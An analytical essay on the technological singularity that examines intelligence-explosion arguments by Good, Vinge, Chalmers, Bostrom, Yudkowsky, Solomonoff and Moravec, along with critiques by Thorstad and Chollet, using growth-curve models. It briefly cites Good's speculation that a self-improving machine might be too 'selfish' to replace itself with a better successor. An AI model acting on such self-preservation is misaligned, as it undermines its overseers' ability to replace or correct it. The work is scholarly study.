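# The technological singularity: how repeated self-enhancement could compress generational change

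## The singularity idea and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machine intelligence rises far above the human level because intelligent systems have taken over the work of making systems more intelligent. This rise is called an intelligence explosion, and the singularity includes both the explosion and its consequences for human history. The idea combines two claims. The first is that a system good enough at design can produce a system better than itself, which can do the same in turn. The second is that these improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for either as evidence for both.

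### Good's argument and Vinge's addition

The statistician Irving John Good stated the core of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine" (Good, 1959). Later authors quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under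 control.

A machine that can design better machines than people can is not obviously able to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, argues that it can if people designed it. In that case, the machine itself is within the reach of human designers. Because it designs better than any human, it can build something beyond that reach, and therefore better than itself. Similar reasoning applies to each successor.

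But the argument contains no quantities. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in the sequence designs a better one, exactly as Good argued, and none of them ever reaches 120. Nor does anything in the argument fix how long each redesign takes. Good did expect speed, though not infinite speed: by an "explosive" development of science, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, meant one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". (The same essay guessed at 1978 for the date. That was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

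Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live and die, whereas people can test them in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster than we do might outpace us as we outpace natural selection.

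Vinge also widened the idea beyond intelligent computers. His 1993 essay lists three other routes to superhuman intelligence: computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He argued that existing models of the world would no longer work for prediction past that point, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the idea could turn out false. If people never manage to automate the complexity of design work, hardware improvement would level off, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

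### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has since taken on too many meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including a horizon beyond which prediction fails and, confusingly, the moment when accelerating growth starts to slow.

Chalmers sorts uses of the term "singularity" by the strength of the claim. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" fits this sense. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity at a finite date. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers treats as the core meaning, a singularity is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

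In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, as a place where some regularity breaks down, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The unambiguous term for a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date is "mathematical singularity". People commonly dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite. That is a fair objection to the strict sense, but Sandberg found few people, if any, who think literally infinite progress is plausible.

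The moderate sense also leaves open whether machines get faster. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines, so that each design cycle is shorter than the last. Either could happen without the other. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

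### Self-enhancement and generations

The machine Good described in 1965 builds its own successor. In a 1962 essay, Good had already suggested letting a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. A present-day counterpart would be an AI model that adjusts its own weights (the numbers set during training) or rewrites the software around it.

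People can also be part of such a loop. If machine intelligence turned out to have a low ceiling, Good thought, the main hope for explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might find a way to raise that ceiling. This differs from ordinary improvement because the enhanced people use their added ability to devise the next enhancement. A drug that only made accountants better at accountancy would not count as self-enhancement, because the accountants would not use their added skill to develop a better drug.

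For AI systems the usual term is recursive self-improvement, but authors differ on how much of the work the AI must do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of the feedback loop, applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that AI has not reached that point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw at least a 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. The broad usage is more convenient for studying growth, because it lets the AI's share of the work rise gradually from a small fraction towards the whole.

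A generation is one completed turn of the loop, in which a system produces a better version of itself, or a better successor, that is available to work on the next one. Generation time is the calendar time a turn takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from a parent to its offspring, or from one infection to those it causes. For AI it can be anything from seconds, when a system rewrites a bit of surrounding software, to decades, when the improvement requires new chipmaking machinery. For Good's specially bred people, it would be at least a human generation, because they have to grow up before they can work on the next improvement.

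### Four growth curves

How a series of generations looks from outside depends on how its capability grows. In each case here, the measure of capability starts at 1. Linear growth adds 1 every year, while exponential growth doubles the total every year. The hyperbolic curve in the table follows the formula 10/(10−t), where t is years elapsed. The logistic curve nearly doubles each year at first but has a ceiling of 100.

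| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 | 91 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value | 91 |

The hyperbolic column grows slowly for most of the decade. It catches up with linear growth only at year 9 and passes the exponential about four days before year 10. Its distinguishing feature is that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years to go from 1 to 2, two and a half from 2 to 4, and a year and a quarter from 4 to 8. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten years, which makes year 10 a mathematical singularity.

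A single equation covers the first three columns. Capability, A, grows at a rate of k × A^p, where k is a constant and p sets how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and growth is linear. With p = 1, doubling capability doubles its growth rate, and growth is exponential. Any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic curve in the table has p = 2 and k = 1/10, so doubling capability quadruples its growth rate.

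Logistic growth requires something that slows it as A rises. Its rate is kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the second term cancels 1 per cent of the first when A is 1, half of it when A is 50, and all of it when A is 100. At year 3 the logistic and exponential columns stand at 7.5 and 8. Measurements of intelligence tend to be too rough to tell the two curves apart at that stage.

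### Why exponential growth is not enough

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, though people often use the term for any fast growth and treat exponential progress in computing or AI as a sign that a singularity is on its way. A quantity that doubles every year in its first year still doubles every year in its fiftieth. The absolute gains become enormous, but the intervals between doublings do not shrink. For them to shrink, the percentage rate of growth has to keep rising. This is called super-exponential growth, and hyperbolic growth is one kind.

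Doubling time differs from generation time because a generation may do much more than double capability, or much less. Ord calculates doubling time by dividing the generation time by the number of doublings that the generation brings. A twelve-month generation that multiplies capability by eight contains three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. Doubling time therefore gets shorter if each generation brings a larger gain or takes less time.

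| Run | Generation times (years) | Gain per generation | Doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ×2, ×2, ×2, ×2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Rising gains | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ×2, ×4, ×16, ×256 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Quicker generations | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | ×2, ×2, ×2, ×2 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| Quicker but smaller | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | ×2, ×1.41, ×1.19, ×1.09 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In the run with rising gains, growth is super-exponential even though generations don't arrive any faster. In the run with quicker but smaller generations, new systems come out at shorter and shorter intervals, but each is only slightly better than its predecessor, and overall growth remains an ordinary exponential. More frequent model releases alone therefore don't show that a company has sped up progress.

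The distinction also determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible. Ord shows that growth with a fixed generation time cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains become, because only finitely many generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Super-exponential growth therefore does not have to be hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow every exponential but still have a finite value on every date. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires generation times that fall towards zero fast enough. The best-known illustration is the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last.

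The same progress can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved by a roughly constant number of Elo points (the standard chess rating) per year, which looks linear. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

The most quoted sign of shrinking doubling times in AI therefore needs careful interpretation. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. A single drop like this fits super-exponential growth and a one-time switch to a steeper exponential equally well. The three models Anthropic names as examples managed about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and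 twelve hours a year after that. The gains were roughly 22-fold and then 8-fold, so on these three points alone the doubling time got longer. I would not read much into three points, in either direction, and the broader trend is better evidence.

Ord also objects that task length behaves rather like the average time between failures, which becomes infinite once a system stops making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. A curve of task lengths could therefore rise to infinity while the system only improved from 99 to 100 per cent reliability on a fairly narrow range of work.

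Whether self-enhancement runs away depends first on the gain per generation, and on whether that gain grows, holds steady or shrinks from one generation to the next. It also depends on generation time, which determines how closely the gains follow one another. Two things slow the process. Improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and some inputs, such as computing power, experiments and the tasks that people keep for themselves, do not speed up just because the designers do. There are also physical or practical limits at which the gains stop or the generation time can fall no further. How much of any acceleration reaches human society is a separate matter, because laws, institutions and habits have their own generation times.

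## The gain per generation: whether better designers build better successors

Good assumed that a better designer builds a better successor, and that the improvements add up to something large. Chalmers split this reasoning into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

The equivalence premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The amplification premise is that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Superintelligence here means AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. "Soon after" means within decades, and the whole sequence may take centuries. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their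 ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

Two arguments support equivalence. The brain is a physical machine, so a close enough simulation should behave as intelligently as the brain does. Natural selection also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers, replying in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his article, gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because intelligence may have evolved by extraordinary luck. However rare the planets where it evolved, we would find ourselves on one of them. But most of the dispute over growth is about other claims. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only what is supposed to happen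 next.

Whether people can go beyond human-level AI depends on the method they use to reach it. If that method is easy to improve, a better version of it will produce a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that having better sex does not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning can be extended, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The improvement only needs to be large enough to move from human level to slightly above it.

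### The induction and the thesis behind it

The amplification premise expresses Good's idea, and Chalmers argues for it by mathematical induction. Let AI(1) be the first system more intelligent than any human, AI(0) be whoever created it, and δ be the difference in intelligence between them. After that, AI(n+1) is a system that AI(n) creates and that is more intelligent than AI(n) by at least δ.

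AI(1) exists, by the earlier premises. If AI(n) exists, it is at least δ more intelligent than its creator, so it can design something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could have designed. Its creator could design AI(n), so the new system is at least δ more intelligent than AI(n), which makes it AI(n+1). After enough repetitions, these increases add up to superintelligence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "δ more intelligent" to "able to design something δ more intelligent". This step relies on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that the definitions rule this out, because each step is at least δ. They do, but the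 problem remains, because if improvements shrink, at some point no system will meet the definition of AI(n+1). Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

A questioner at one of his talks offered a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. A superteacher is defined as a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. An AI designer can change what corresponds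 to the pupil's brain, but that difference is a fact about AI that Good's argument alone does not establish.

### When the gains shrink

Chalmers points out that the thesis could fail if a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total would then stay bounded, as with the halving gains in the earlier example, and a system that starts at 100 would never get past about 121.4. The percentages add up to 20, and compounding adds only slightly more.

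The table starts every run with the same 10 per cent and varies how each later gain compares with the one before.

| Each gain compared with the one before | First gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | levels off at 1.21 times the start |
| Nine-tenths as large | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% | levels off at 2.65 times the start |
| Equal | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 100 times the start after 49 generations |
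| A tenth larger | 10%, 11%, 12.1%, 13.3% | 100 times the start after 20 generations |

The second and third runs look almost alike for several generations, but one of them never triples. Someone with only imprecise measurements of the early generations could easily mistake one run for the other.

Ord shows that gains can shrink for ever and still add up without limit, provided they shrink slowly enough. Suppose each gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. The first two gains match Chalmers's failing case, but this series eventually passes every level. However, it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to grow a hundredfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. The absence of a ceiling therefore proves very little unless we have some idea of how fast the gains fall.

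### Doing without a scale of intelligence

All of this assumes that a single quantity called intelligence applies to people and machines alike, which many researchers doubt. Chalmers therefore restates the argument with two capacities, G and H, neither of which has to be intelligence.

G has to be self-amplifying. This means that we must be able to create systems with more G than we have, and that among the systems that descend from us, any increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the highest G a system can give its successor. H is something we care about for its own sake. It can follow G loosely, as long as for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If both conditions hold, then, absent defeaters, both G and H will explode.

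His example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is a specific reasoning ability. People can plausibly write programs that program better than they do, and those programs could write still better ones. H may rise more slowly than G, however. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold rise in H takes 49 generations when H rises in proportion to G, but 73 when it requires a thousandfold rise in G.

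The restatement makes the argument more modest. An explosion in programming ability would spread to other abilities only as far as they correlate with it, which Chalmers thinks is more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. He adds that a system need not have a valued trait if it can build others that do. For example, excellent designers might create happy systems without being happy. The argument still relies on the proportionality thesis, but the thesis now concerns G. This is an advantage because programming ability is easier to test than intelligence.

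### One example from the history of computing

Chalmers argues briefly for expecting proportionate gains. He claims that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to an increase well above 10 per cent in the next generation. Even among humans, he writes, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

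Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single favourable moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics do not dispute that design gains were once proportionate or better, but they deny that this lasts through a long run of self-improvement, partly because good ideas become harder to find.

He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not fix the example, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and Turing's results are a good reason to think it was large.

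Both objections succeed against the example. The second weakens the argument from G and H less, because that argument never required intelligence and design ability to be the same thing. But the argument still lacks a relevant observation, and the early history of computing cannot provide one. A designer with a measured advantage would have to build another designer, and we would have to measure how much of the advantage was passed on.

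### Bostrom's ratio

The proportionality thesis combines how good the designers are with how hard the next improvement is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two factors in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, as Thorstad presents it, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

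Bostrom's model starts with human designers who apply constant effort and double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Constant effort can produce regular doublings only if recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence, falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. The system then contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence. If it begins by contributing as much as its human designers, and I is its intelligence as a multiple of that starting point, growth is proportional to (1 + I) × I. The 1 is the human effort, the first I is the system's own effort, and the second I comes from the falling recalcitrance.

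Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months instead of 18. It grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Nearly all the growth falls in the last few weeks, as on any hyperbolic curve.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's growing effort produces only exponential growth. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, because the added difficulty cancels out the added effort. The model is therefore only as good as the evidence that improvements get easier, and Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons for thinking they do.

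Three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid self-improvement are plausible but modest. Engineers might quickly improve the first brain emulation, and a system might absorb a much larger store of knowledge, such as the entire Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but denies that it would add up to an explosion. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for instance, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Two further reasons are that a single clever software insight might be enough and that a system might cross a threshold into improving itself by general reasoning. Thorstad thinks these restate the hope for an explosion rather than give evidence for it. That is a little harsh on the threshold argument, because the switch from human to machine designers is exactly what the model is about. But Bostrom's case, as Thorstad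 reports it, includes no measurement of how recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, behaves after that switch.

The historical evidence is even weaker. Bostrom based his 18-month figure on growth in computing capacity and advances in software, but Thorstad replies that doubling computing capacity is not the same as doubling intelligence. The effort behind that growth was not constant either, since spending on semiconductor research rose steeply.

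### Exponential inputs, linear scores

Thorstad bases his most general objection on the gap between growth in computing capacity and growth in intelligence. He draws on a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance improved only about linearly. Over fifty years, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which few people would claim. If intelligence lags so far behind hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in hardware, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster hardware growth.

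Ord points out that linear gains in Elo chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning, and that nothing about chess makes either one the true scale. The same is true of the 33 million figure, which is 25 doublings on a logarithmic scale and sounds much less absurd when put that way.

That reply covers the two board games, but the other three fields don't use Elo, so it doesn't automatically apply to them. A similar problem can arise, though, wherever a score has a maximum. A system that goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent correct gains nine points and then less than one, even though it cuts its errors tenfold each time. Still, some of the slowdown is surely real, since it would be odd if all five fields had happened to choose scales on which exponential progress looks slow.

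Ord proves that if two measures rise without limit together, growth that reaches infinity at a finite date on one also does so on the other, though it can be super-exponential on only one of them. In Bostrom's model, for example, counting one point of intelligence per doubling turns the 18-month doublings into a steady climb with constant recalcitrance, so the apparent fall in recalcitrance was partly an effect of the units. The explosion at month 18 remains, because on this scale the system's contribution to its own design has to double with every point.

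The proportionality thesis has the same problem. Chalmers acknowledged from the start that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He responded by requiring scales that match our intuitions, so that "far more intelligent" means what it seems to mean. This helps little, because people have little intuition about minds well above the human level. We can therefore infer little about an explosion from either "10 per cent more intelligent" or "only linear improvement" until someone connects the scale to the design of the next system. Thorstad is right to demand that connection from advocates, but his own evidence does not supply it either. It shows how additional hardware improves chess programs and weather forecasts, whereas the dispute is over how much a better AI researcher improves AI.

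### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed studying that relation directly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers.

He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, built under the physicist Enrico Fermi at the University of Chicago in 1942. The decisive number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron eventually gave rise to. While k was below 1, pulling out a control rod a little raised the neutron count, which then settled at a new level. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes and would have gone on doubling. The reactor had changed only slightly, and its behaviour had changed completely.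 (Yudkowsky is careful to add that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intends no argument by analogy.)

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this outcome resembles Thorstad's: most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each linear step in performance. Suppose a million units of work produce an improvement equal to the base-10 logarithm of the work, which is 6. If the system adds those 6 units to its original million and tries again, it gains 6.000003, so reinvestment has made almost no difference. In an "intelligence combustion", k is barely above 1, AI research remains the work of a whole economy, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a single system can improve itself over short periods without waiting for new chip factories.

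Yudkowsky defends the third position, using evidence from human evolution to argue against the fizzle. If each step in intelligence required exponentially more optimization, the later steps should have taken vastly longer than the earlier ones. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that agriculture, science and computers have all produced compounding gains even though people could not use those gains to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

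This is decent evidence that intelligence near the human level was not exponentially hard to improve, at least for natural selection. Yudkowsky himself calls the short version "incredibly oversimplified". *New report*, a summary of the same work, adds the complication that part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge, and not from individuals being cleverer. A one-time gain is little evidence about the next step. Natural selection also lacked a feedback loop, since better brains did not make it better at designing brains. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how hard the steps are, but not about how much a better designer helps.

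### Minds and their surroundings

The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), culture and technology have also been growing, and Hanson expected such trends to produce superintelligence eventually without any special mechanism. Chalmers replied that the timing matters. At that rate, scores would rise 90 points in three centuries, which would be impressive but nowhere near the gap between a person and a mouse. Hanson noted that humanity as a whole has made a gain that large over the past 100,000 years. Compressing it into a few centuries would require an enormous speed-up, and Chalmers did not think that Hanson had argued for one.

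Their disagreement depends partly on whether intelligence belongs to an individual or to a civilization. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, one of the commentators most convinced that a singularity is likely, raised a related question about what would count as an intelligence explosion. If every mind in a society sped up by the same factor, the people inside might notice nothing, because everything around them would have sped up too. Outsiders would probably be unable to follow the whole process. Chalmers thought that some things would not speed up, which would let those inside detect the change, but he agreed that faster thinking is hard to distinguish from better thinking. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might use no idea beyond human reach and still be far above us by any practical standard. So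 even if later generations soon stopped gaining intelligence, greater speed and numbers could produce something close to a singularity.

François Chollet, an AI researcher and creator of the programming library Keras, denies that intelligence can explode on its own. In a 2017 essay he argued that it is always part of a larger system of body, surroundings, other people and culture. In a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that the current bottleneck is the environment, not the brain, and that most human intelligence resides in civilization. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his most direct challenge to the growth premise, that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

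That last observation proves less than it seems to, because organised groups routinely design modern microprocessors, which no single brain has done, and Chalmers's AI(0) can be a group. Yudkowsky answered the rest of the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had invoked the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains regularities, and that some methods exploit more of them than others. For example, a rule that predicts a coin's next toss from the proportion of heads so far does well on a coin with any bias, while a rule that always assumes 73 per cent heads does well on only coins with that bias. A person does better still by also noticing when heads and tails alternate. A mind can be "specialized" in so broad a class of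 problems that the word means little. Human brains, for example, work on the Moon, though nothing prepared them for it.

MIRI answers the claim that intelligence resides in civilization with the example of Go. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from other masters. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, used neither and reached a level far above human play after three days of games against itself. This is a striking counterexample for Go, where the rules fit on a page and every game ends with a clear result, but it is uncertain how well it carries over to other fields. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. AI research includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a cheaper training method works, but there is no automatic score for choosing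 a good research direction.

In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursively self-improving systems are real but typically do not explode, because improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. Chalmers had already answered similar worries about embodiment and culture by saying that designers can give an AI a body and a society of other AIs. That is a good defense of the possibility of intelligent machines but a weaker defense of the growth premise, because a robot body or a laboratory then has to improve along with the mind, and they will not all improve at the same rate.

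In a later post, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He says raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, and at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Alex Towell quotes the post and mostly disputes it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Ord mentions the technical version of Chollet's view, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns data, computing and built-in knowledge into new skills. If intelligence is bounded in this way, the gains per generation must eventually shrink to nothing. There could still be a great deal of growth first, depending on how close intelligence is to the bound now. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit.

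### How much the thesis has to cover

The proportionality thesis is hardest to defend when it covers every possible mind and an unlimited number of generations. Chalmers needs only a narrower version, which can be restricted to one type of system, one size of gain and a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. The type might be language models trained in a particular way, provided that each can produce a better model of the same type. Brilliant people who are poor designers would then not count against the thesis.

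The number of generations over which the thesis must hold depends heavily on the gain per generation. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each but only seven if each generation doubles the one before. Thorstad's strongest point is that advocates must defend growth over many orders of magnitude, and that even mild diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles. This is a serious objection if the increase takes 49 small steps. It is much weaker if the increase takes seven large ones, because diminishing returns have fewer cycles in which to compound, though each of those steps is a bolder claim.

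The restricted thesis remains a conjecture that may hold for some systems for some number of generations. Neither Turing's example nor the record of chess programs settles it. One way to make it testable, which Ord describes in recent economic models, is to measure efficiency instead of intelligence. For AI systems that already do research as well as people, efficiency is the number of them that a fixed stock of computers can run. If their research doubles that number, twice as many researchers are available to work on the next doubling. Strictly speaking, this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because the same systems could also work on making themselves cleverer. But researchers are easy to count, and the proportionality thesis becomes the question of whether twice as many of them can achieve the next doubling in less time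 than the last one took.

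## The time per generation: how successive generations could arrive faster

How much work researchers finish in a calendar year depends on how many there are and how fast they think. In a speed explosion, the researchers are computer programs that design faster computers and then run on them, so each generation takes less time to design than the last.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave the argument a mathematical form, which later authors usually retell with round numbers. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines of equal ability then take over. Two years later the machines have doubled the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The next doubling again takes two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The doubling after that takes six months, then three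 months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, about a day and a half of the four years is left, and infinitely many doublings still have to fit into it. Yudkowsky published this version in 1996 and expected a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

Chalmers adds a gain in intelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years, even though the percentage gain never grows. But a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations at that rate, and the 49th would have to finish in about a fifth of a microsecond, during which light travels less than 70 metres. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out continuing the series indefinitely, but he claims that speed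 and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

### Solomonoff's own version

Solomonoff assumed in his model that the price of computing halved every four years. He thought at most several thousand computer scientists were responsible for progress in the field, and he imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. Once the machines matched the human community, the combined workforce would have doubled, and he reasoned that the price would then halve every two years.

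Two equations describe the loop. The workforce, c, grows at a rate of R × x, where R is yearly spending on machines and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. More researchers therefore make computing cheaper at a faster rate, which lets the same spending add more researchers. Together the equations make the growth of c depend on c², so for any positive level of spending the workforce reaches infinity at a finite date.

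If one year's spending at the starting price would buy a workforce equal to all human computer scientists, the "infinity point" comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices offset most of the cut. Solomonoff thought a machine with the computing power of a brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. On his hardware figures alone, the loop would start in about 2025 and reach its infinity point around 2036.

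He did not believe in the infinity, because in science, he wrote, an infinity of this kind usually means that the equations break down as they approach it. But he thought it very likely that the workforce would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That forecast relies on the part of the curve he distrusted. In his equations, the workforce reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, when the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. Nobody can design a new kind of chip, build a factory for it and install the product in two weeks. The weak point of the speed explosion is therefore the physical time a generation takes, even if the designers think very fast.

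### How quickly the intervals have to shrink

The argument still works if each interval shrinks by less than half. If every generation takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many of them fit into ten times the length of the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest speed-up that would be enough.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that computers produce the world's knowledge and that computing power rises exponentially with that knowledge. He then decided this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is merely exponential. But if it rises with the square of knowledge, for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec was surprised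 that so modest a relation produced this result.

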